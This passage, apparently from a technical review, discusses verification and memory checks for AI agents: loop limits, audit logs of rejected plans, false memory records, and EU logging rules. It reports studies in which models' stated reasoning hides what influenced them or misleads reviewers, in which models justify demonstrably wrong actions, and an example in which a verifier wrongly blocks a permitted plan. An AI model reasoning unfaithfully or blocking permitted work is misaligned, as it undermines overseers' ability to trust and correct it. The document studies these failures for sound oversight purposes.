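The agent needs a citation to get a reading, but the only citation it produces is the reading itself. A weaker rule that checked only whether the cited record exists would accept the third attempt.

To fix this, the program can list the required readings when the task begins and mark each one "missing". The query for San Francisco then cites its entry on that list. Control checks that the entry is still marked "missing" and that the call would supply the reading, then lets the call run. Once the reading arrives, the program marks the entry "found", and the same citation no longer justifies a query. If the reading expires, the program changes the entry back to "missing". Exempting all reads from the citation rule would be simpler, but Control could not catch an irrelevant read.

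### Bounds on the loop

Even a good rejection message can't guarantee that the model will change its proposal, so the program needs limits that don't depend on the model:

- **Turns:** a cap on passes through the loop stops an agent that keeps making different but useless proposals.
- **Retries:** a cap on attempts at one step stops resubmission early and leaves turns for the rest of the task.
- **Time:** a deadline also catches a tool that never replies, provided that the program can interrupt a call in progress.
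- **Spending:** a budget catches a few expensive calls that a turn limit would allow. The program has to check the likely cost before each call.

Nested limits multiply. If a planner gets three attempts, each attempt allows ten turns, and each turn calls the model up to three times, one request can cause 90 model calls. An overall limit is therefore useful even when every part has its own limit.

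Any of these limits can also cut off a legitimate long task. When an agent reaches one, the program should report what is finished and what isn't, because forcing the agent to give a final answer could hide the missing work.

### Missing bounds in published projects

Agent frameworks already offer such limits, but developers sometimes omit them or apply them to the wrong part of the program. *When Agents Do Not Stop* looked for the resulting faults with IAL-Scan, a program that reads an agent's source code without running it. IAL-Scan works as follows:

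1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored state, loops and limits, including behaviour that comes from one of eight agent frameworks.
2. It links these parts into a graph and finds the cycles, the paths by which execution can return to an earlier point.
3. It keeps cycles that a running agent can reach and that repeat a costly call or add to the agent's state.
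4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, and neither does a turn cap on an inner agent when the outer loop is the one that repeats.
5. A language model filters out doubtful cases, and people review the rest.

IAL-Scan ended up with 74 reports across 6,549 Python projects. Reviewers confirmed 68 of them as faults, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms, because the code had an effective limit that IAL-Scan failed to connect to the loop.

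| Path without an effective bound | Faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 | 4 |

One retry fault occurs in the LiteRAG project, where a planner asks a language model for a plan and, if the verifier rejects it, execution returns to the same model call. The code has no retry cap, deadline or budget for this loop, so it can keep running as long as the model produces unacceptable plans.

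When the model returns an empty answer, an Nvidia example assistant adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one makes the prompt longer.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but this is probably an undercount. A review of alerts from two other detection methods found seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed, and the study excludes loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the source code. The reviewers confirmed the faults from the code, so the figures don't measure how often these agents got stuck.

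### Warning after the call

A program can also let a suspicious call run and warn the model afterwards. AMD's GAIA, a toolkit for building agents that run on its Ryzen AI computers, does this for repeated writes. *fix(agents): early dedup for repeated mutation tool calls* (kovtcharov-amd, 2026) added this behaviour in June 2026. Previously, a small model that repeated a write, such as marking the same email as read, wasted about four planning steps before a general loop detector stopped it. The model could also miss the last item in a series of writes. Now the first repeat still runs, but GAIA then adds a message telling the model to plan again. The six unit tests check whether GAIA detects the repeat, but not whether models follow the message.

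The warning lets a legitimate second call take effect even when the detector wrongly flags it, but it also lets a harmful repeat take effect.

The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let f be the chance that the repeat is intended, M the loss from blocking an intended call, and H the harm from running an unintended one. Blocking is better when

(1 − f) × H > f × M

For marking an email as read, H is close to zero, so a warning is enough. For a $50 payment that is equally likely to be intended or a mistake, the expected harm from running it is $25. If blocking only requires the user to spend about $2 worth of time confirming the payment, the expected loss from blocking is $1, so the verifier should hold the payment until the user confirms it.

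## Keeping rejected plans for audit

SCL stores the plans that Control rejects as well as those it approves, so that a reviewer can later find out why the agent dropped an option. Kim illustrates this with a task-allocation example in which Control rejected a plan by mistake. Such mistakes are another reason to keep rejected plans, though Kim doesn't mention it.

### Plan A and Plan B

The agent has to divide five tasks among four employees, match the tasks to their skills, balance the workload and email the result to a manager. No employee may receive more than 40% of the tasks, and each has capacity for two.

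| Employee | Listed skills | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Data analysis, statistics | Financial report | Financial report |
| Bob | UX design, prototyping | Interface mockups, dashboard | Dashboard |
| Charlie | Backend, APIs | Backend APIs | Backend APIs |
| Dana | Frontend, React | Frontend integration | Interface mockups, frontend integration |

Control rejects Plan A because Bob has "2 major tasks = 40% workload". The model then proposes Plan B, which moves the mockups to Dana. Control approves it as balanced, and the agent emails it to the manager.

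Plan A gave Bob two of the five tasks, which is exactly 40%, and the rule forbids only more than 40%. The plan was also within Bob's capacity. Control should have accepted it, so the rejection was a false block. Plan B then gave Dana the same share that Control had just refused for Bob.

A stricter reading of the limit doesn't rescue the verdict. If each task goes to one person, four people can't cover five tasks unless someone takes at least two:

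⌈5 ÷ 4⌉ = 2, and 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

A verifier that consistently refused 40% would reject every complete plan, and the agent would keep proposing plans until it ran out of budget. This agent finished only because Control applied the limit differently to Bob and Dana.

The word "major" suggests that Control may have weighed the tasks by size. If so, frontend integration would have to be small enough for Dana to take on alongside the mockups. But Kim gives no task sizes, and his rule is based on the number of tasks.

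The mistake probably made the result worse. Bob is the only employee listed with UX design and prototyping skills, which interface mockups need. Plan B takes the mockups away from him and leaves him with the dashboard, which Alice or Dana could arguably have built. Control still approves the plan with the comment "skill alignment intact".

If the log kept only accepted plans, an auditor couldn't see the wrongful rejection. The log would contain only Plan B, in which nobody exceeds the limit, and the model's plausible reason for choosing it, which is that Dana has frontend expertise and capacity.

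Kim presents the episode as a success, in which Control enforces a constraint and the agent recovers. The trace may be an illustration rather than output from a real run, since none of the six tools listed for the published experiment looks up employees, but the arithmetic is wrong either way.

### What a rejection record should contain

A useful record of a rejected plan contains enough information for someone else to repeat the check. For the rejected plan, SCL stores `{plan: "A", reason: "Bob overloaded"}`. The allocation and the 40% figure appear only in the printed trace, so a reviewer with only this entry couldn't find the mistake.

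| Field | Entry for Plan A | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal as made | All five assignments, and the model's reason | See what Control refused |
| Rule and version | No employee above 40% of tasks, version 1 | Apply the same rule again |
| Values compared | Bob: 2 of 5, or 40%; limit: 40% | Check the arithmetic |
| Verdict | Rejected, with the time | Compare the verdict with the rule |
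| Records consulted | The task list and four employee profiles, by address and version | Check the inputs |
| Replacement | Plan B, by identifier | See what the rejection changed |

With these fields, code can repeat the check for every rejection in the log. For Plan A, it would evaluate 40 > 40, get "false" and flag the verdict. Replaying an LLM judge's decision is less conclusive because the judge may answer differently the second time. Records of these decisions also need the judge's model version, instructions and full input.

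If Control refused a plan in March and accepted the same plan in April, the recorded rule version lets a reviewer tell whether the rule had changed or Control was inconsistent. After a developer corrects a faulty rule, the program can also use the version to find every plan that the faulty rule refused.

A textbook chapter on AI-assisted chip design, Harvard's *Running the Lighthouse Loop* (2026), gives a fuller example of a rejection record. A design loop compares three chip designs, which must process each frame within 8 milliseconds and use no more than 3 watts. One design ranks first at 4.5 milliseconds on a simple estimate that ignores most of the overhead of moving data. A more detailed estimate gives 8.8 milliseconds and 3.2 watts, so the loop rejects the design. The record keeps the design's identifier, the software versions, both estimates, the failed test and a reason that includes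 the limits. The numbers are invented for teaching, but a reader can confirm the rejection from the record alone.

The chapter keeps failed designs so that a later search doesn't rediscover them, but notes that there is no evidence a rejection would hold for a different workload. The same caution applies to rejected plans. If Bob's capacity rises next month, a rejection based on his old profile shouldn't count against a new plan.

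### What the log can't explain

A complete log would show that the model proposed Plan A, that Control rejected it under a particular rule, and that Plan B replaced it. It wouldn't show why the model chose either plan, because the stated reasons are only the model's own account. It also wouldn't include options the model never proposed, such as moving the dashboard to Alice.

Studies test a model's stated reasons by changing the input and checking whether the model mentions that the change influenced it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest.

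A keyword count found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These rates depend on the counting method, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. SCL's "because" field is part of the final output, so it may omit an influence that the thinking text mentions. Storing the thinking text would help where the model's provider makes it available.

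*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) had models play poker and compared their reasoning, their stated decisions and their moves. When Claude Haiku 4.5 put its decision on a separate labelled line, its move contradicted that decision 0.7% of the time. When a program instead tried to extract the decision from free text, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4%, largely because the text mentioned several possible moves. A log should therefore store the decision in its own field.

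Haiku was less reliable at applying its own rule. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the minimum needed to continue at 0.167. It restated its rule to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the minimum by more than 0.05, but then called instead. Errors of this kind made up a third of Haiku's classifiable mistakes but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Kim's Control made a similar error with the 40% limit. Code can catch both errors if the log contains the rule and the values.

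A model's written reasoning may have played little part in producing its answer, even when it leads logically to that answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from models' written reasoning. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, it changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. Strong models may not need written steps for some of the tasks, such as sentiment classification and school mathematics.

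*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that a model's reasoning can mislead a reviewer in two ways when the model departs from a task that requires faithfulness to a source. Claude Sonnet's reasoning usually argued that the source was misinformation, which looks responsible to a reviewer who doesn't know the task. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. The log should therefore also include the user's original instruction.

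A reviewer might ask another model to explain a decision, but this can add a false justification. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) had models explain 20 actions that were demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them, and Gemini justified 19. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but asking a model to explain Plan B could well produce a fluent defence of it.

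An experiment is better evidence of what caused a decision. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits a prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had misled the model.

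A reviewer of Plan B could similarly swap Bob's and Dana's names, or remove the rejection of Plan A, and see whether the model still gives Dana the mockups. The reviewer would need the exact input, model version and settings, and couldn't run the test if the provider had withdrawn the model. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system costs about $1–2, so checking one disputed decision is cheap, but checking every entry in a large log would be expensive.

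### Whether to show rejected plans to the model

A program can keep rejected plans for reviewers only or also show them to the model. Models can learn from failures, but an error left in the prompt can lead them to repeat it.

Some of the evidence for learning comes from single runs. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This fits with agents reusing what they learned, although some types of error may be easier to recover from.

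Remembering failures can also help an agent with later tasks. In an example from *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent needed ten pieces of evidence on several topics. Without memory, it made one general search and selected tools that covered 20% of the requirements. With a memory of failures, it split the request into five searches and covered 80%. With a memory of successes, it reached the same coverage in five turns instead of ten.

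*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that when the memory stored condensed runs, successes worked best, but when it stored general principles, failures worked best for one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2.

Other experiments show that seeing a failed attempt can make a model's next attempt worse. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong solutions to hard but solvable problems and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and that of the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9% to 18.8%. Labelling the solution as wrong and warning the model not to copy it didn't restore accuracy. In an arithmetic puzzle, attempts made after seeing a wrong solution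 were also closer to it in structure than attempts made without it.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the effect on a task that needs T successful tool calls in a row. If each call fails with probability ε, an attempt succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)ᵀ

The model assumes that ε, the error rate per call, rises after a failed attempt. Gumaan (2026) fitted the model to coding tasks and reports in *Feedback That Backfires* that ε was 7.1 times as high after a failure. For illustration, with ten calls and an initial ε of 1%, a clean attempt would succeed 90% of the time and a retry 48%.

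In experiments on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, Gumaan tested which part of the failure record leads a model to repeat a failed call. When the models chose among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The text of the call accounted for 83% of this effect. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

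Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, because the model then received the same prompt that had produced the failure. SCL's pseudocode creates the same situation when it stores nothing after a refusal. Larger models may behave differently, but a program can easily replace the refused plan with a description in the next prompt.

Removing old material can still help when the agent doesn't need it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Gemma 3 12B could carry out longer tasks when it saw only the most recent turns, which exposed it to fewer of its past mistakes. This worked because each step depended only on the current state, whereas an agent dividing work among employees still needs the profiles it read at the start.

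A stored rejection can also harm later tasks if a model turns it into a general lesson. A model might conclude from "Bob overloaded" that Bob can't handle two tasks, which contradicts his profile. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 355 cases in which an agent with a memory of lessons failed a task that it had always solved without the memory. A language model judged that 52% of the failures came from a stored item that the agent had followed, most often one that was wrong.

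The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a summary and the complete record of the run it came from. It instructs the agent to consult the summary and record when a lesson comes from a failed run, lacks detail or conflicts with another. The average score over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records. An agent that followed the link from "Bob overloaded" to a full record of the rejection could see that Bob's share was within the limit.

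Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's actions, and how a model can then infer the same rule from the record of those actions. For example, if a bad lesson leads an agent to give Bob only one task at a time for a month, a model summarising that history could conclude that one task is his limit, even after someone has deleted the lesson.

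An alternative method keeps the records of runs and their outcomes, writes guidance for each task when needed, and discards it afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. Faulty actions in old records can still influence new guidance, but the store keeps no inferred rules.

These results favour keeping the complete rejected plan outside the prompt and showing the model a short description generated by code. For Plan A, the description would list Bob's share and the limit, both 40%, which might also reveal the mistake to the model. The model could open the full record if it needed more detail. In later tasks, the program should check whether the rule or the employee profiles have changed before it shows the rejection again.

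### Protecting and reviewing the log

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it without leaving a trace. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing the text changes the fingerprint. The program calculates each record's fingerprint from the record and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone later replaced "Bob overloaded" with another reason, the fingerprints of that record and every later one would no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the program should regularly send the latest one to a system that the log's operator can't alter.

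The chain can't reveal a rejection that the program never logged. The program can make such gaps visible by numbering each proposal and logging it before Control checks it. A number without a verdict then shows that something is missing. The chain also doesn't guarantee that a record was true when the program wrote it, so "Bob overloaded" would pass every integrity test even if it were false.

That entry is also a false statement about an employee, and it could affect how a manager sees him. EU data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. The program can correct the entry by adding a new record that marks the verdict as wrong. To allow erasure, it can encrypt the personal details, store them separately, and put only the fingerprint of the encrypted text in the chain. Destroying the key then makes the details unreadable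 without breaking the chain. Any copies in summaries or backups need separate treatment.

Storage is rarely the main cost. If a company's agents produce 10,000 rejections a day at two kilobytes each, the records take up 20 megabytes a day, or about 7 gigabytes a year. Saving the full prompt with each rejection would take much more space, but the program can store shared material such as employee profiles once and refer to it by version.

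Reading the records is far more expensive. At two minutes each, the same 10,000 rejections would take 333 hours of work a day. Code should therefore replay the checks first and send any mismatches to a person. Reviewers can then look at rejections close to a limit and a random sample of the rest. If 5% of the remaining rejections are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

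1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The reviewer still has to recognise the mistake, which is much easier when the record shows the values and the rule side by side.

### The EU's logging requirements

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, which must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

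The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks to workers based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics. An agent like Kim's might be high-risk, depending on whether an employee's listed skills count as personal characteristics.

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. High-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

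Article 12 doesn't mention rejected plans, but they can contain evidence of faults that are relevant to monitoring. In Kim's example, the approved plan contains no sign that Control misapplied its rule, which weakens any argument that approved actions and their results are enough to monitor a system. The six-month minimum may be too short if an employee challenges an allocation later. Keeping every record indefinitely would conflict with the data protection rule against storing personal data for longer than necessary, so the provider needs a retention period it can justify.

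## When a stored record is false

Both checks described so far test proposals against the memory store. If a record is false, a wrong decision that cites it can pass the citation check, and the verifier rejects the repeated tool call that would expose the error.

### One wrong temperature in both checks

Suppose San Francisco is at 68°F and Miami is at 72°F, but the agent's memory lists Miami at 82°F. The agent must book a flight if either city is above 77°F and send an email if neither is. Given the real temperatures, it should send the email.

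The model proposes the flight and cites the Miami record. The record exists, its value matches, 82 is greater than 77, and no other Miami reading contradicts it. The proposal passes all five citation tests, and Control approves the booking. If the model had asked for Miami's temperature again, Control would have found a stored result for the same call and refused to repeat it.

With no Miami reading at all, Control would have decided both proposals correctly.

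| Proposal | No Miami reading in the store | False 82°F in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Miami flight | Rejects it for lack of evidence | Approves it |
| Query Miami's weather | Approves it | Rejects it as a repeat |

A false record can also block an action. If the store wrongly lists an email as sent, the duplicate rule stops the agent from sending it. An expiry time would eventually let the agent query Miami again, but the agent may book the flight before then.

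The core experiment in Kim's second paper used mock tools with fixed outputs, so it couldn't show the effect of a false record. Kim leaves three questions open: how Control handles malformed or conflicting data from real services, whether it can detect a misleading tool by comparing new evidence with memory, and how memory stays current when conditions change during a task. The duplicate rule makes it harder to detect a misleading tool, because a new Miami reading can contradict the old one only if Control lets the agent fetch it.

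### Where false records come from

Tools can return wrong values. Simple validation catches a missing field or a temperature of 820°F, but it misses a wrong reading of 82°F because that value is plausible. Kim's live travel demonstration handled more than 150 queries and failed on two, both because a service timed out. A plausible but wrong temperature would probably have counted as a success, so the demonstration doesn't measure how often tools return false readings.

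Models make mistakes when they extract facts from text. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured these mistakes in commercial and open-source memory systems. They fed each system long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users, then compared its stored entries with a list of about 15,000 facts. They also had the assistant make false statements that the user never confirmed. In one example, a user's friends are Linda and Joseph, the assistant calls them Linda and Mark, and the system stores Mark.

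| System | Listed facts stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Unconfirmed statements ignored | Updates made correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% |

MemOS stored the most facts but also accepted more than half of the assistant's unconfirmed statements. Memobase ignored most of those statements but also missed most of the facts. When the researchers added irrelevant material to the conversations, accuracy fell to between 26% and 46% for the systems they could score.

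Several details qualify these figures. In the shorter conversations, entries that matched a listed fact scored between 86% and 92% for accuracy, so many of the errors were in entries that matched none. GPT-4o did the scoring. At least three of the benchmark's authors also worked on MemOS, which did best on several measures. The rates apply to records that a model writes from conversation, whereas a tool wrapper that copies a temperature into a typed field skips the extraction step.

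**Updates and merges** can damage a correct record. In HaluMem, systems made a wrong update in about 1% of cases or fewer, but few facts reached the update stage, so the low rate is weak evidence that updates are reliable. Missed updates were far more common, at 37% to 94% in the shorter conversations. A missed update leaves a false record if the old fact is still in the store, but often the system had never stored it. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, adds that a merge can produce an entry that contradicts itself when the agent misjudges which piece should take priority.

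**Records from another task or user** can be false for the current one, even if they were true originally. Kim's travel task has a threshold of 77°F in one version and 55°F in another. In the second version, San Francisco is at 64°F, Atlanta at 73°F and Miami at 90°F. All three are above the threshold, so the agent should choose San Francisco, the coolest. If it used the old threshold of 77°F, it would choose Miami, the only city that qualifies. The program can prevent this error by including the user and task in each record's address, but this also rules out some useful sharing between tasks.

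Outsiders can also plant false records deliberately.

### How far an early error spreads

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, traced wrong answers to their origin in a memory system for conversations with text and images. The system answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly, and they could identify the first faulty stage for 394 of these. That stage was writing the record in 18% of the 394 and updating it in 10%. Together these are about 110 failures, or 6% of all questions, although some of the faulty records were missing a fact rather than stating a false one.

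The researchers then planted errors in the memory needed to answer questions that a larger model had answered correctly. They replayed each conversation twice, once with the error and once with a harmless reordering of the same sentences. A false value produced a wrong answer in 45% of 133 cases, compared with 2% after reordering. Deleting the fact did so in 28% of 130 cases, compared with 3% after reordering. At the end of the conversations, 80% of the false values were still in memory. Of the wrong answers that followed from a false value, 97% quoted the false record as evidence.

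False values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory held the fact, but by only 10 points when another record or image still supported the right answer. A strict duplicate rule keeps an agent in the first situation because it prevents the store from ever holding a second reading.

An error can also persist after it stops appearing in replies. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in the third turn of a conversation and tracked it for 12 more turns, using two 7-billion-parameter models. One turn later, the share of ordinary replies containing the error had risen by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. After 12 turns, the increase was only 4 and 7 points. By then the conversation had often moved on to other subjects, and direct questions about the fact could still bring the error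 back. A run of good answers is therefore weak evidence that the stored records are free of errors.

The false statement gradually disappeared from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but it stayed in a store that kept a separate entry for each turn. Separate entries are better for auditing, though false ones remain until someone or something corrects them.

Rewriting a false record does not correct it if the rewrite discards the source. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested agents that kept a running total and compressed their memory at every step. In the longest chains, one wrong subtotal planted at the start made about seven of the eight steps wrong, for both a Llama model and a Sonnet model. A correction at the end recovered little. No step went wrong without the planted error, which suggests that the cause was the lost source rather than the repeated compression. The samples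 were small, with 24 chains per setting for one model and 16 for the other.

Wang and colleagues studied faulty rules that a model can infer again after someone deletes them. These are harder to trace than reused records, which a program can find by following links back to them. A rule inferred again is a new record that cites real runs, so its links lead to evidence that looks sound.

### Looking for conflicts between records

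Code can compare two readings for the same city taken at nearly the same time. Readings of 82°F and 72°F taken two minutes apart can't both be right, but the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Showing both to the model and letting it choose may not resolve the conflict, because models often use memories badly even when they have the right one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that 61–62% of the errors in three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. For one of them, A-Mem, the share was 74% in cases where memory conflicted with other evidence.

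Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, take this choice away from the model. Their controller, published in September 2026, runs after retrieval and decides whether the model should see the retrieved memories. It uses three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- **Relevance** is the highest similarity between the question and any retrieved memory.
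- **Reliability** measures how far the relevant memories agree with each other.
- **Risk** depends on the topic, with health, law and finance near the top.

Reliability R combines the average similarity s between pairs of relevant memories with φ, the share of pairs that conflict:

R = s × (1 − φ)²

If three memories have an average similarity of 0.8 and one of the three pairs conflicts, R is 0.8 × (2/3)², or about 0.36. Without the conflict, R would be 0.8.

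The controller turns each signal into a list of 16 numbers, reversing risk first so that a higher risk lowers confidence. It projects the lists mainly onto separate directions and adds them, with the most weight on relevance and the least on risk. The length of the combined list, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is the confidence C. The angle between the combined list and the relevance list gives a consistency score α, the cosine of that angle. The final score is

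C_final = C × (0.3 + 0.7α)

If C is 0.8 and α is 0.9, the final score is about 0.74. Three thresholds divide the scores into four ranges, which determine whether the model uses the memories, uses them as a supplement, answers without them, or declines to answer. With thresholds of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a score of 0.74 means the model uses the memories.

The experiments put both correct and incorrect answers in the store. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered falsely.

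| Model and questions | No memory | All retrieved memories | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-E4B-it, TruthfulQA | 23.0% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| deepseek-v4-flash, TruthfulQA | 16.0% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| deepseek-v4-flash, HaluEval | 8.3% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash, high-risk TruthfulQA | 12.4% | 10.7% | 0.0% |

The controller removed the harm that conflicting memories had caused the Gemma model, but Gemma still did no better than it did without memory. With the stronger DeepSeek model, the controller did no better overall than plain retrieval. Its clear gain was on high-risk questions, where it often declines to answer. Refusals also account for much of DeepSeek's low error rate in general. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek declined about 88% of the questions both with plain retrieval and with the controller.

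The controller adds about 0.14 milliseconds per decision once retrieval has computed the inputs to the similarities, while asking a language model to assess its own answer took 2.0 to 4.7 seconds. However, the controller chose correctly between using and rejecting memories in only 61.2% of cases. Any one signal alone reached 58.1%, which is no better than always making the more common choice, and a simple statistical classifier trained on the same signals reached 63.3%.

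This controller would miss the false Miami reading because it has no other record to compare it with. When there are fewer than two relevant memories, the controller sets reliability to 0.5. Adding the true reading might not help. The conflict detector looks for negation, opposed yes/no answers and antonyms, and "Miami is 82°F" and "Miami is 72°F" contain none of these. The two sentences are also very similar, which would raise the reliability score. Several copies of the same error would raise it too, for instance a false reading, a judgment based on it and a summary of both. A verifier should therefore count independent sources rather than records.

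### A second source for costly decisions

Kim imagines that a future version of SCL might learn from experience to require at least two sources for financial decisions. The value of this rule depends on how independent the sources are. Suppose two weather services are each wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.04% of cases. If a tenth of each service's errors come from a faulty station they share, the figure rises to about 0.23%, nearly six times as high.

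The rule can also require work beyond the extra call. If the two services' errors are unrelated, exactly one of them would be wrong in about 4% of cases. When the difference affects the decision, the agent needs a third source or a person to settle it. The extra work is acceptable before a booking or a payment, but wasteful before a harmless step such as drawing a picture.

The program can instead quarantine new records until something confirms them, which takes less work. It stores the 82°F as "unconfirmed", and the model can plan with it and cite it to justify further reads, but not a booking. The assistant's claim about a friend called Mark would also be stored as unconfirmed until the user confirmed it. Quarantine delays the agent, and a record that nobody can confirm stays unusable for important steps, so the designer has to decide which tools are trustworthy enough for their results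 to skip quarantine.

### A re-verify request

Neither defence works if the duplicate rule blocks the confirming call. The store needs a separate kind of request, exempt from that rule, for checking a record the agent already has. In the travel task it could work like this:

1. The request names the Miami record and the booking that depends on it.
2. Control confirms that the call only reads data, that the booking does rely on this record, and that the agent hasn't already used its re-verification for this booking.
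3. The program queries a different weather service if it can, and stores the 72°F under a new identifier.
4. Code compares the two readings. Because they fall on opposite sides of the 77°F threshold, it marks both as "contested" and holds the booking.
5. A third service returns 71°F. The program confirms the 72°F reading and marks the 82°F as wrong.

Without the limit in the second step, a model stuck in a loop could label every repeated call a re-verification. Querying a different service can catch errors that the original tool may repeat, such as always converting units wrongly. A second call to the same tool catches only temporary faults, such as a corrupted reply.

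The program should make the request itself before any step with serious consequences, since the model is unlikely to flag a record that looks normal. Jiang and colleagues had a model check its own answers against its memory, and it detected no error in two thirds of the cases where they had planted a false value. When told that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to its reasoning, because the cited record seemed to support the answer.

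### Correcting the record and what depends on it

Once the program detects that the 82°F reading is wrong, it should correct it as it would a wrong entry in the audit log, by adding a new record and keeping the old one. The verifier then has to ignore superseded records when it checks new proposals, or a proposal that cites the 82°F reading could still pass.

The program also has to find everything derived from the false value, such as the judgment "Only Miami is hot" or a pending hotel reservation. Jiang and colleagues marked each altered record in their experiments, along with every later record that incorporated it. In ordinary use, the program can find such records if the store links each judgment to its evidence. Without those links, it would have to recheck every later entry.

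There is good reason to correct a false record in the model's prompt as well as in the memory store. Xiao and colleagues tried three repairs shortly after planting an error. Restoring only the conversation reduced the error's remaining effect on direct questions by 27.5%, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. They tested this on one small model.

Jiang and colleagues applied their repair method to every answer and let the model decide what to repair, without telling it which answers were wrong. The method fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of 1,244 correct ones, and it needed extra model calls for every question. Jiang and colleagues expect that when every record agrees on the same false value, finding the error will require information from outside the memory, such as a fresh reading from another weather service.

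## Measuring whether the check works

A memory check can stop an agent's mistakes, but it can also block good steps, add delay and cost money. Only comparing the same agent with and without the check can show whether it helps overall. Kim tested SCL in two papers. The first compares SCL with four other agents that run on the same language model. The second replaces the model with a scripted program and adds a public demonstration with GPT-4o.

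### The first SCL experiment

Kim used three scenarios: the travel task (Scenario A), the email task (Scenario B) and the conditional image-generation task (Scenario C). In the email task, the agent also revises its draft against a short checklist.

Each scenario has 12 templates, and Kim filled in each template with ten random seeds. In the travel task, the seeds change the cities, the thresholds and the order of the checks. This gives 120 episodes per scenario and 360 per agent. Every agent used the same base model, tools and settings. Kim doesn't name the model.

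Three of the four rival agents are versions of ReAct. The first is the standard version. The second, "Zero-shot ReAct", has minimal instructions and no persistent store. The third, "ReAct DocStore", can look up documents but keeps no structured record of the task. The fourth agent, Self-Ask with Search, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines the answers.

In the table, goal fidelity is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final output follows the instruction, including its formatting. Memory fidelity is the share of episodes in which the agent correctly reused its earlier readings when it made its decision.

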